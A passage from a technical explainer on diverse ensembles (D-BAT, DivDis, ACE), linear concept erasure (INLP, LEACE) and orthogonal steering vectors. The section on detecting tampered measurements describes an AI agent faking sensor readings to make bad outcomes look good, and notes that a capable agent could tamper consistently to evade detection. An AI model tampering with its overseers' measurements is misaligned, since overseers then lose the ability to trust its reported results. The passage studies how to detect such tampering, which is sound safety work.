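The gain on Office-Home is within the noise. The unlabelled data need not closely match the test data. When the joined pictures in the unlabelled data showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, accuracy still rose from 50.0% to 58.0%. On tumours, accuracy was 88.8% with unlabelled images from a hospital other than the test hospital.

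D-BAT also helped flag unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on five categories of small photographs, then tested them on photographs from a different collection. On these, an ordinary ensemble often gave a class more than 90% probability, while the D-BAT ensemble mostly stayed below 70%. The D-BAT ensemble's accuracy on the familiar categories was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

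They also note that the method can fail when training and unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart. The second member can then learn to recognise which kind of input it has received and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. It disagrees with the first member as required, without having learned a second cue.

### DivDis: statistical independence

Lee and colleagues avoid rewarding total disagreement for a related reason. A classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another uses the same features, so complete disagreement does not show that two models rely on different ones. Their method, DivDis, therefore trains members to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled inputs, so that knowing one member's answer does not help predict another's.

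The penalty for a pair of members is the mutual information between their answers, which measures how far the frequencies of the four answer combinations are from what they would be if the members answered independently. Suppose two members each answer yes on 50 of 100 unlabelled inputs. If each combination occurs 25 times, the mutual information is zero. If the members always agree or always disagree, it is at its maximum of one bit.

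A member could make its mutual information zero by giving the same answer to every unlabelled input. A second, optional term prevents this by penalising a member when its proportion of yes answers is far from an expected value, such as the proportion of yes labels in the training data.

DivDis trains all its members at once, as separate output layers, or "heads", on one shared network. Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary step, because it processes a batch of unlabelled inputs as well as a labelled one. Additional heads add little to either.

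In a small test, Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on points in two opposite quadrants of a plane. The heads spanned the whole range of straight boundaries that separate the two groups. This is close to the best case for covering a version space, because a single angle describes each hypothesis. If 20 boundaries are evenly spread over the 90-degree range, any boundary in that range is within 2.25 degrees of one of them. Each extra dimension adds another angle and multiplies the number of members needed for the same spacing.

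In a version with three input features, the independently trained models of an ordinary ensemble all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads relied on different features. Ordinary ensembles can therefore lack variety even when no feature is simpler than the others.

### Choosing a member with a few labels

The second stage of DivDis selects one head. The developers rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, label the top few, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, but one label was enough to find the better of two heads on the images that join a digit to a car or truck.

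Choosing a head takes few labels because the heads are already trained. A label on an input where two heads disagree counts for one and against the other, whereas training a new model on the same label would change that model only slightly. On two data sets with perfectly matching cues, DivDis with four labels from the new conditions did better than two methods that trained further on 128 such labels.

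The developers can also label inputs picked at random, which lets them do the labelling in advance. But if the heads disagree on 10% of inputs, only one random label in ten helps to choose between them. Another option needs no labels from the new conditions. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of two heads on a single training image, which both heads classified alike. One head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, so a person who knew that the photograph mattered could choose the second head.

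None of this helps if no head is close to the intended hypothesis. Lee and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds-CC, a version of the bird pictures in which every training image shows a land bird on land or a waterbird on water. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model is least accurate on. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8%, and choosing the better member with labels raised this only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%.

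### ACE: confident disagreement on a few inputs

Daniels and colleagues argue that both losses implicitly assume a particular rate of conflict between the cues in the unlabelled data. D-BAT's loss is smallest when members disagree on every unlabelled input. DivDis's is smallest when their answers are independent, which means disagreeing on half the inputs if the answers are balanced. In real unlabelled data, the cues may conflict on 5% of inputs or on 80%.

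Their method, ACE, takes a lower limit on the share of mixed inputs, which they call the mix rate, and rewards disagreement only on that many inputs. It assumes F concepts (their word for cues) and trains F members. A *disagreement pattern* is a list of the members' answers that is neither all yes nor all no. For two members, the patterns are no–yes and yes–no. Training repeats these steps on each batch of unlabelled inputs:

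1. For each pattern, calculate how probable it is on each input, by multiplying the probabilities that the members give to their answers in that pattern.
2. Select the inputs on which the pattern is most probable, up to a quota set by the lower limit.
3. Train each member towards its answer in that pattern on the selected inputs, as if the answer were a true label.

The loss makes the members more confident in disagreements they already have and does not apply to the other inputs. The quota is close to zero early in training and grows to its full size over a set number of steps.

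The loss on unlabelled data has one term for each mixed pattern of the F cues, or 2^F − 2 terms in total. The D-BAT and DivDis losses have one term for each pair of members.

| Concepts and members (F) | Terms in ACE (2^F − 2) | Pairs in D-BAT and DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 45 |

The number of members grows in proportion to the number of cues, but the number of terms grows exponentially. Daniels and colleagues mostly used 64 unlabelled inputs per training step. With two members and a lower limit of 50%, each of the two patterns gets a quota of 16 inputs. With ten members and the same limit, each of the 1,022 patterns gets 0.03 of an input, which rounds down to none. Giving every pattern one input would take a batch of 2,044.

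A variant of the loss pools the quotas and selects the most probable combinations of input and pattern overall. This avoids the problem of fractions but does not ensure that every pattern, or every member, gets a share. All the experiments used two members, so they do not show how ACE behaves with more.

### How much conflict the unlabelled data contain

Benoit and colleagues tested how the two earlier losses depend on the unlabelled data. To compare the losses alone, they trained DivDis's members one after the other, as in D-BAT. In their first example, the data are points on a plane. The intended rule depends on horizontal position, but the first member has learned a rule based on vertical position. The two rules agree on all the training points.

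They proved that if the two rules conflict on every unlabelled point, D-BAT's second member is the intended rule, while DivDis's has a boundary 45 degrees away from it. If the rules conflict on half of the points, DivDis finds the intended rule, but D-BAT's second member is the exact opposite of the first and misclassifies all the training data. At 75% conflict, DivDis's boundary is 34 degrees away from the intended rule's.

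The D-BAT and DivDis losses each set how often the second member should disagree with the first. When half of the unlabelled points resemble the training data, two consistent members must agree on that half. D-BAT penalises this agreement, and the penalty grows without limit as the members become more confident, so it overrides the training labels. DivDis's loss is smallest at 50% disagreement, which is the rate the intended rule produces.

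The same pattern appeared when a small network learned from digits joined to cars or trucks. Away from the best proportion for each loss, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither adjusting α nor adding members made up for it. On a larger set of photographs of faces, in which gender matched hair colour throughout the training data, the differences were smaller:

| Unlabelled faces on which gender and hair colour conflict | D-BAT | DivDis, one member at a time |
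|---|---|---|
| All | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Half | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| None | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Here the wrong proportion cost one or two points, as long as the unlabelled data contained plenty of conflicts.

Daniels and colleagues found the same ordering in experiments on six image and text data sets, with conflicts on 10% to 100% of unlabelled inputs. DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. With its lower limit set to 10%, ACE did better than the other methods when 10% of inputs had conflicts, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With the limit set to 50%, it did better than the others when at least half of the inputs had conflicts, but did poorly when fewer did.

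They also prove when the intended pair of concepts minimizes each loss. For ACE, it does so whenever the true frequency of each pattern is at or above its quota. For D-BAT, the concepts must conflict on every input, and for DivDis they must be independent. Many wrong pairs can also minimize the loss, so meeting the condition does not ensure that training finds the intended pair.

ACE thus replaces an exact requirement with a lower limit, but someone still has to set it. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a series of limits and watching the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same while the limit is below the true rate and rise once the limit exceeds it. The signal was very strong on the artificial data sets and moderate on realistic ones. They describe their cut-off as ad hoc because they chose it knowing the true rate.

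A further difficulty is that the two mixed patterns can occur at very different rates. In the face photographs, one made up 49% of the unlabelled data and the other only 1%. Separate quotas worked better on balanced data and pooled quotas on unbalanced data. The choice made a large difference, so developers need some idea of how often each pattern occurs.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a problem from AI safety. Suppose people judge an AI agent's work by several measurements, such as sensor readings, and the agent can tamper with them so that a bad outcome looks good. On a trusted set of examples, the measurements are always right, so a model trained on these examples could learn to predict either whether the outcome is good or whether the measurements look good. On the untrusted set, about 10% of the examples that look good are fake.

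The agent never tampers when the outcome is really good, so the two members can disagree only when the measurements look good and the outcome is not. ACE then needs only one term. The right member can also be identified without labels, because it is the one that answers no where the two disagree.

The experiments used small language models, with 350 million and about a billion parameters, on two data sets. The score was the area under the curve for telling real successes from fake ones. On the first data set, about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method. On the second, made up of generated stories, ACE scored well above the simple baselines and DivDis, but again below the best method.

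That best method looks for cases in which the measurements contradict one another. A capable agent might tamper with all of them consistently and leave no contradiction. ACE did not use the separate measurements, so it could still apply in that case, but the experiment did not test such an agent. Aligned AI, which employs two of the authors, partly funded the work and has applied for a patent on ACE.

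Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that, whatever the quota, two members can disagree over an unrelated feature while both still fit the training labels. The risk is greater when the untrusted examples differ from the trusted ones in other ways, as in this study, where the untrusted examples were also harder.

### More members or a better network

If members are missing cues, adding members should help. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best of ten networks for each combination of method and data set, and tested whether using up to five members could close the gap to the best network. They assumed that someone always picks the best member. The table shows averages over three runs.

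| Data and method | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, best member so far | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, newest member | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis, best member | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, newest member | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Office-Home, DivDis, best member | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

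The first row is constant because D-BAT keeps its earlier members, so the best result so far cannot fall, and no later member beat the second.

The form of D-BAT's penalty offers an explanation. Suppose that on some input the first member confidently answers yes and the second confidently answers no. A third member with probability p of yes then has a total penalty of

−log(1 − p) − log(p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. With only two possible answers, the third member cannot disagree with both of the others, and the loss pushes it towards having no opinion. Office-Home has 65 categories, so a third answer is available there, and the newer members stayed about as accurate as the second, though they hardly improved on it. Benoit and colleagues did not test this explanation.

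DivDis got worse as the number of members rose towards 64. A preliminary investigation suggested that training no longer reduced the disagreement loss properly beyond about eight members, because the loss averages over all pairs. With 64 members there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical members add almost nothing to the average. Benoit and colleagues suggest that penalising the most similar pair might work better. Testing D-BAT with 64 members would have taken too much compute, since it trains a separate network for each.

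The choice of network made a much larger difference. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached 70.5% with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had first learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The same design fell to 49.4% when its earlier training had used no labels. A vision transformer, a different design, reached 22.7% with labelled ImageNet training. On Office-Home, that transformer was the best for both methods, and D-BAT reached 79.2% with it, against 61.9% with the second-best network. (Lee and colleagues' figure of 82.4% for DivDis came from a different build of Waterbirds-CC and from training with altered copies of the images.)

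Benoit and colleagues also tested whether the members were strange functions of the kind that dominate the count of consistent hypotheses. They trained two networks from different starting weights on the same labelling and measured how often the two agreed on new inputs. For small photographs with a made-up second cue, agreement was 0.83 for the true labelling and 0.63 for a labelling that was random on new inputs. It was 0.82 and 0.81 for the labellings found by D-BAT and DivDis, so training avoided the strange functions and found labellings about as natural for a network as the true one. But these labellings were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

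### Why two members are often enough

Lee et al. and Pagliardini et al. mostly found two members sufficient, although Benoit et al. argue that covering every possible labelling could take exponentially many. Two were enough partly because several of the benchmarks have two built-in cues, such as digit and vehicle, bird and background, or hair colour and gender, though the tumour images and Office-Home do not. With two cues there are only four consistent hypotheses. Once the first member has learned one cue, the hypothesis that disagrees with it on every mixed input is the other cue, so a third member could add only "both" or "either".

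With more cues, the three losses no longer single out the cues. The following results come from working through each loss for members whose answers depend only on the cues:

- **D-BAT.** If the first member is "first cue", the best second member gives the opposite answer to the first cue on every mixed input. With three cues, this rule agrees with "second cue" on four of the six mixed patterns. With ten cues, it does so on 512 of 1,022, which is chance level. The pair flags every mixed input but includes only one cue.
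- **DivDis.** Suppose all eight patterns of three cues are equally common. The three single cues are independent of one another, so they have no penalty. The rule "an odd number of cues are yes" also fits the training data and is independent of each of them. With ten cues there are 512 such rules, one for each set with an odd number of cues, and every two of them are independent. Only ten of the 512 are single cues.
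- **ACE.** With three members, six equally common mixed patterns and exact quotas, the loss is zero whenever each mixed pattern produces a different disagreement pattern. There are 6! = 720 ways to arrange this, or 120 different ensembles if the order of members doesn't matter. One of the 120 consists of the three cues, and another consists of their opposites on every mixed input.

With two cues, the corresponding calculations leave only the pair of single cues for DivDis and ACE, and for D-BAT when the first member is a single cue. With more cues, inductive bias has to determine which remaining solution is learned. This may work well, because "second cue" is simpler to learn than "an odd number of cues are yes". It would not help if the intended cue were hard to learn and a combination of easy cues were available.

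In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues used three cues that each predicted the training labels perfectly. One was the true division of ten photograph categories into two groups, and the other two were artificial labellings. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one artificial labelling, and a ResNet-18 the other. They used D-BAT to train two members on the photographs where all three labellings agree, and prepared two sets of unlabelled photographs. In each set, the true labelling was always the opposite of one artificial labelling and unrelated to the other.

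| True labelling is the opposite of | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling the fully connected network learns first | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The labelling the ResNet-18 learns first | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT succeeded when the true labelling was the opposite of what the first member had learned. In the other cases, the second member still learned the opposite of the first, but this matched the true labels only about half the time. The labelled data and the method were the same in all four cases, so whether two members were enough depended on which cue the network learned first and on how the unlabelled data combined the cues.

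### Larger data sets and joined features

Most of these experiments have been small because they need suitable unlabelled data and the computation to compare every pair of members. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification* (2024) extends the approach to ImageNet. It identifies hard labelled examples during training and makes the members disagree on those, without comparing every pair. This suits data in which the cues sometimes fail, since the failures are likely to be among the hard examples. When k cues match every training label, no labelled example contains a conflict between them, so disagreement on hard examples cannot separate the cues any better than disagreement on easy ones.

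DOREEN (2026) concatenates features instead of listing hypotheses. The counting argument makes this attractive, because ten cues placed side by side take up only ten numbers, and a final layer can express "both", "either" or any other weighted combination of them without a separate member for each. The version space is still as large as before, though. Many of the rules that the final layer can express fit the original training data equally well, so choosing among them requires labelled examples in which the cues conflict.

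## Orthogonal directions that carry the same information

Researchers can also search for new cues inside a trained network. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The weights of a linear classifier on the activations form a direction in that space. If one direction predicts the label, a researcher can remove it from the activations and look for another one orthogonal (perpendicular) to it, much as the gradient penalty makes ensemble members rely on perpendicular input directions. Repeating this search often yields dozens or hundreds of directions that predict the label. But ten members that read the same cue along ten orthogonal directions will still fail together, so an ensemble gains little unless the new directions carry new cues.

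### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a widely used version of this search, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They wanted to delete information, such as gender, from the vectors that represent words and texts, so that no linear classifier could recover it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the label from the vectors.
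2. Subtract from each vector x its component along w, which leaves x − w (w · x) / (w · w). The classifier's score is now zero for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new classifier is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After step 2, every training vector is perpendicular to w. Gradient descent from zero weights only adds multiples of the training vectors, so the new weights are also perpendicular to w. The procedure guarantees this even if the new direction carries only a weak copy of the old information, so orthogonality is not evidence of a new cue.

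On GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers, a linear classifier could at first tell words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, which is chance level. For 393,423 short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 100, 150 or 300 classifiers in turn, depending on how they represented the text. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions encode gender, and that many of these are subtle signals that people would not think of. In support, they reported that removing ten INLP directions cut the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", cut it only to 80.7%.

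However, the labels in the word experiment came from a single direction. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the 7,500 most "male" and 7,500 most "female" words by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Removing this one feature still took many rounds of the search.

### Why information survives a round

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose each input has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and the two classes are equally common. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) for the yes class and (−0.5, −0.5) for the no class, so the class means differ by (1, 1). Each activation has independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

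The best linear classifier weights each activation by its mean difference divided by its noise variance. This gives the weights (1, 0.25) and the score x₁ + 0.25x₂, which is right 71% of the time. INLP then removes the direction (1, 0.25). The mean difference has a component of

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / (1² + 0.25²) = 1.25 / 1.0625 ≈ 1.18

times this direction, so what remains of it is

(1, 1) − 1.18 × (1, 0.25) ≈ (−0.18, 0.71)

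The classes still have different means, and a new classifier with weights proportional to (−0.25, 1) can use this difference to be right 57% of the time. The difference remains because the best classifier's direction is not the direction in which the class means differ. The best classifier gives less weight to the noisier activation, so removing its direction takes away less of the signal in x₂ than in x₁.

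The new classifier does not add any information. Its weights are perpendicular to those of the old one, since 1 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 1 = 0, but the noise in the two scores has a covariance of

1 × (−0.25) × 1 + 0.25 × 1 × 4 = 0.75

which corresponds to a correlation of 0.33. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the class means are 1.12 apart on the old score and 0.37 apart on the new one, and 0.37 is exactly 0.33 times 1.12. The new score therefore separates the classes only as far as its correlation with the old score implies. Anyone who already knows the old score learns nothing more about the label from the new one.

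The covariance of two linear scores with weights u and v is uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This equals the dot product of u and v for every u and v only if each activation has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Scores with perpendicular weights can therefore still be correlated, and so statistically dependent.

We can bring the data into that form first, a step called whitening. In this example, halving x₂ makes both noise variances 1. The mean difference and the weights of the best classifier both become (1, 0.5). Removing that direction leaves no difference between the means, so INLP stops after one round. The number of rounds therefore depends on the units of the activations, which are unrelated to the number of cues.

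### Removing the information in one step

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, attribute INLP's many rounds to the classifier it mostly used, the support vector machine. This classifier places its boundary according to the points closest to the other class and ignores most of the points further inside. Removing its direction rules out a perfect separation afterwards, but can leave most points in the two classes well apart. They propose mean projection instead, which removes the direction in which the class means differ. In the example above, that direction is (1, 1), and what remains depends only on x₁ − x₂, which has the same mean in both classes.

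Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear erasure succeeds exactly when all classes have the same mean. The theorem holds for convex loss functions, including the log loss that networks usually minimise. For such a loss, replacing every input with its class mean never raises a linear classifier's average loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes every input identical, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the loss. Removing one direction is therefore always enough for a yes/no label, and n classes require removing at most n − 1.

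Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear edit that makes the class means equal while changing the data as little as possible on average. It whitens the data, removes the direction in which the whitened means differ, and then reverses the whitening. In the example, this subtracts 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, a rescaled version of the best classifier's score, from both activations. INLP subtracts a multiple of the same score along the classifier's own direction, (1, 0.25), while LEACE subtracts it along the mean difference, (1, 1).

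| Edit to the two activations | Mean difference left | Accuracy of the best linear classifier afterwards | Average squared change to an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 71% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (−0.18, 0.71) | 57% | 1.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 5.5 |
| Mean projection | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.0 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.1 |

Two rounds of INLP remove both dimensions, so nothing at all remains of the input. In a space with hundreds of dimensions the loss is less complete, but many rounds still delete much that has nothing to do with the label. The gap between INLP and the single-step methods is also large on real data:

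| Data and label | INLP | Single-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, male or female | 14 rounds to reach 50.5% accuracy | Mean projection, 1 direction, 50.6% |
| Word vectors, male, female or neutral | 12 rounds to reach 34.9% | Mean projection, 2 directions, about 34% |
| Activations of the language model BERT, 18 parts of speech | 20 rounds, 360 dimensions, still better than guessing | LEACE, 17 dimensions |

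The later rounds of INLP can improve word vectors without finding any further traces of gender. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds, distances between the vectors matched human judgements of similarity better than before, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. They suggested that gender had been distorting the distances. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any longer. One mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions gave an average correlation of 0.478, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447, so the improvement came mainly from reducing the number of dimensions.

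This matters to researchers who delete a feature to test whether a model uses it. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT with INLP did the most damage at layer 6. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the test with LEACE, the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. They consider the INLP result hard to interpret because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, which could harm the model whatever those dimensions encode.

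### What linear erasure leaves behind

Counting directions can also miss information, because a feature may be present in a form that no linear classifier detects. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover the gender of words with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 81.6% after one mean projection. Suppose two cues, x₁ and x₂, are independent coin flips coded as +1 and −1, and the label is yes when they match. Both classes then have the mean (0, 0), so there is no direction to remove and LEACE leaves the data unchanged, yet the product x₁x₂ determines the label.

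Equal class means are also a weaker guarantee than the phrase "no linear information" suggests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples well by class when the means are equal. Suppose the score is always 0 for the no class, and for the yes class it is +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both means are 0, but a randomly chosen yes example scores higher than a no example 90% of the time, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced data set correctly. The theorem in *LEACE* still holds, because a convex loss penalises the rare −9 heavily enough to cancel the gain from the other yes examples. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn of the same weakness, since a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its points.

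The guarantee also applies to the data set as a whole, not to each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier may be unable to detect gender across all biographies but still detect it among the nurses. For example, the mean difference between men and women could be +1 among nurses and −1 among surgeons, and cancel out overall. In tests on BERT vectors of the biographies, a classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

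### Eight hundred directions for writing code

The largest count of orthogonal directions comes from steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards some behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, July 2024) describes an experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions.

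He started from a vector that made the model answer in Python code when he added it at layer 8. He then used gradient descent to find another vector that produced the same average activations at layer 16 on one prompt. After every step he removed any component along the original vector or the vectors already found, so each new vector was exactly orthogonal to all the others. He repeated this 1,558 times before the remaining vectors shrank to zero. Well over 800 of the vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python, and the effect carried over to other prompts. For about the first 700, the model's probabilities for the next word were almost the same as with the original vector.

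If each orthogonal direction were a separate feature, this small model would have more than 800 features for writing code. Jacob G-W considered a milder version, in which the model stores several copies of common features so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with its other activity, but he doubted that this would require 800 copies. He also considered that the vectors might be artificial inputs unlike anything the model produces by itself. One sign of this was that the new vectors were about 20 long, compared with 7 for the original, and no longer produced code when he shortened them to 7. But he had not penalised length during the search, so shorter vectors might exist. He proposed checking whether any of the vectors appear in the model's activations when it writes code without steering, but did not report doing so.

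A reader reran the experiment with the published vectors. On a different, everyday prompt, the reader compared the layer-16 activations under one coding vector with those under each of the others. The activations pointed in nearly the same direction, except under the last vectors, which also did not always produce code. Random vectors at layer 8 led to much less similar activations at layer 16. The layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear, so they can map many orthogonal inputs to almost the same output. The search explicitly optimised for similar layer-16 activations, but only on one prompt, so finding them on another is informative.

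### How little each direction needs to share

Another explanation, from the discussion of the experiment, is that there is one direction d for writing code and that every vector found has a small component along it. Geometry limits how large that component can be. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between d and any set of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If M orthogonal directions all have a cosine of at least c with d, then

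M × c² ≤ 1, so c ≤ 1/√M

If 800 orthogonal vectors all have the same cosine with d, that cosine can be at most 0.035. At most 11 orthogonal vectors could each have the cosine of about 0.3 suggested early in the discussion.

Such a small component could still be enough if the vectors are long. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along d. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 to have the same component. Shortening a new vector to length 7 reduces its component to 0.25, which fits the finding that the shortened vectors don't work.

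Averages of the vectors also support a shared direction. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of 20/√n. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore the length, they produced code. This is expected if the vectors share a component along d, because those components add up while the rest of each vector points in a different direction. Without rescaling, the average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, but its length was only 4.5, and even single vectors failed at length 7.

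A shared component probably explains only part of the result. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.022 with any given direction, and about one in 18 has a cosine of at least 0.035. If a shared component of that size were enough, random vectors of length 20 would also make the model write code fairly often. The search may have succeeded more reliably because gradient descent also chose the rest of each vector to disturb the later layers as little as possible.

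The 1/√M limit applies only to exactly orthogonal directions and disappears if a search tolerates small overlaps. Suppose each vector combines 0.3 of d with 0.95 of its own direction, which is perpendicular to d and to every other vector's own direction. Any two of these vectors have a cosine of 0.09, and a 2,048-dimensional space has room for 2,047 of them. A penalty on squared cosines would be only 0.008 per pair, so members trained with it could look almost perfectly diverse while sharing a substantial component along d.

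*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a broader test, covering two models and five traits. It reports that adding orthogonal components to a steering vector, or extracting the vector by a different method, led to equivalent behaviour, and that varying the prompts did not reveal a difference. Steering worked reliably, but the paper argues that because many different vectors have the same effect, the effect alone can't show that any one of them represents a particular concept. The experiments used only middle layers, and the amount of redundancy may differ in other models.

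If 800 copies of a model were each steered by a different vector, with all the vectors orthogonal to one another, the copies would behave nearly the same. An ensemble of them would flag almost nothing, and choosing among them would be pointless.

### Many cues, one direction

Counting directions can also undercount cues. Suppose a layer stores ten perfectly matching cues in ten separate activations, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. All the training data then lie on one line, as they do with matching cues in the input. INLP's first classifier weights the ten activations equally, and removing its direction turns every training vector into zeros. LEACE also removes one direction, so both methods would give a count of one cue instead of ten.

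With noise, INLP can find more than one direction, but the number of cues still can't be determined from the training data. In the two-dimensional example, x₁ and x₂ could record two different cues that always matched, or the same cue with different amounts of noise. The training data have the same distribution in both cases, so INLP finds the same two directions, (1, 0.25) and (−0.25, 1).

The two readings lead to different behavior in use. If there are two cues, inputs with only the first cue average (0.5, −0.5). The two classifiers score that average 0.375 and −0.625, so they tend to disagree on such inputs, and the pair can help flag the conflict. If there is only one cue, such inputs never occur, and the classifiers still disagree on about 38% of inputs, but only because of noise.

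To tell the two readings apart, we need data in which the cues don't always occur together. In the noise-free case with ten cues, the training data vary along one direction. If the cues varied independently in new data, the activations would vary equally along ten directions. Researchers could count these directions without labels, but they would still have to check that each one predicts the label in training, because activations vary for many reasons unrelated to the cues.

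Knowing how many cues there are does not identify them. When ten independent cues have equal variance, any ten mutually perpendicular directions divide that variance equally, so the covariance of the activations cannot distinguish one set from another. Requiring statistical independence, which is stronger than zero correlation, can sometimes identify the original cues. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* suggests such constraints as a possible way to make steering directions identifiable but does not test them.

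How often the cues conflict in the new data also matters. When two cues are coded as before and each is yes on half of the inputs, the share of variance along (1, −1), where they differ, equals the share of inputs on which they conflict. With conflicts on 5% of inputs, only 5% of the variance lies along (1, −1), and the other 95% lies along (1, 1), where the cues agree. If conflicts are rare and the activations are noisy, the variation due to a second cue may be too small to distinguish from noise.

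## When a few extreme hypotheses are enough

Searching for cues one at a time takes at least one ensemble member per cue, and even a complete list of cues leaves out the rules that combine them. Two members that each use every cue can flag all mixed inputs without such a list, however many cues there are. One predicts yes as rarely as the training data allow, and the other predicts yes as often as they allow.

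### Two members for any number of cues

Let the member "all" answer yes only when all k cues are yes, and the member "any" answer yes when at least one cue is yes. With two cues, these are the rules "both" and "either". There are three kinds of input:

- If every cue is yes, both members answer yes.
- If every cue is no, both members answer no.
- If the input is mixed, at least one cue is no, so "all" answers no, and at least one cue is yes, so "any" answers yes.

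The two members therefore disagree on exactly the mixed inputs. Every consistent function of the cues gives the training label on the other two patterns, so two such functions can disagree only on mixed inputs, all of which the pair flags. None of these flags is needless, because "all" and "any" are themselves consistent hypotheses that disagree on every mixed input.

With ten cues, these two members flag every input on which any of the 2^1022 consistent functions disagree. The size of the version space doesn't matter here, because the ten single-cue hypotheses already disagree on every mixed input, and extending the class to all 2^1022 functions adds no disputed inputs. The lower limit of k/s members allows such a pair, since both members use every cue.

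If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, both rules compare the sum of the cues with a threshold, k − 1 for "all" and −(k − 1) for "any". Developers who know the cues can write these rules directly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, because every threshold between −k and k fits the training data and nothing pushes two members towards opposite ends of that range.

The pair is as poor at recovery as it was with two cues. On every mixed pattern, one of the two members is right, but if the designers meant "first cue", the correct member changes from pattern to pattern, so a person has to supply the answer.

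Asking a person about every mixed input can take a lot of work. If each of ten cues independently has the wrong value on 2% of inputs, about 18% of inputs are mixed. If each cue is wrong on 20% of inputs, about 89% are mixed.

### The most specific and most general hypotheses

The pair is the simplest case of an idea Mitchell developed for version spaces in general. One hypothesis is *more general* than another if it labels positive every input that the other does, and the other is then *more specific*. The specific boundary, S, contains the consistent hypotheses for which no other consistent hypothesis is more specific. The general boundary, G, contains those for which no other consistent hypothesis is more general.

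The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, works through a small example. A program learns which articles a person reads from four yes/no features: whether an article is about crime, academic, local, or about music. A hypothesis lists the values that an article must have. At the start, G contains the rule "reads everything" and S the rule "reads nothing". Five articles narrow them down:

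| Article | Did the person read it? | S afterwards | G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, not academic, not local, music | Yes | crime, not academic, not local, music | everything |
| The same without music | Yes | crime, not academic, not local | everything |
| No crime, academic, not local | No | unchanged | crime; not academic |
| No crime, not academic, local | No | unchanged | crime; not academic and not local |
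| Crime, academic, not local | Yes | crime, not local | crime |

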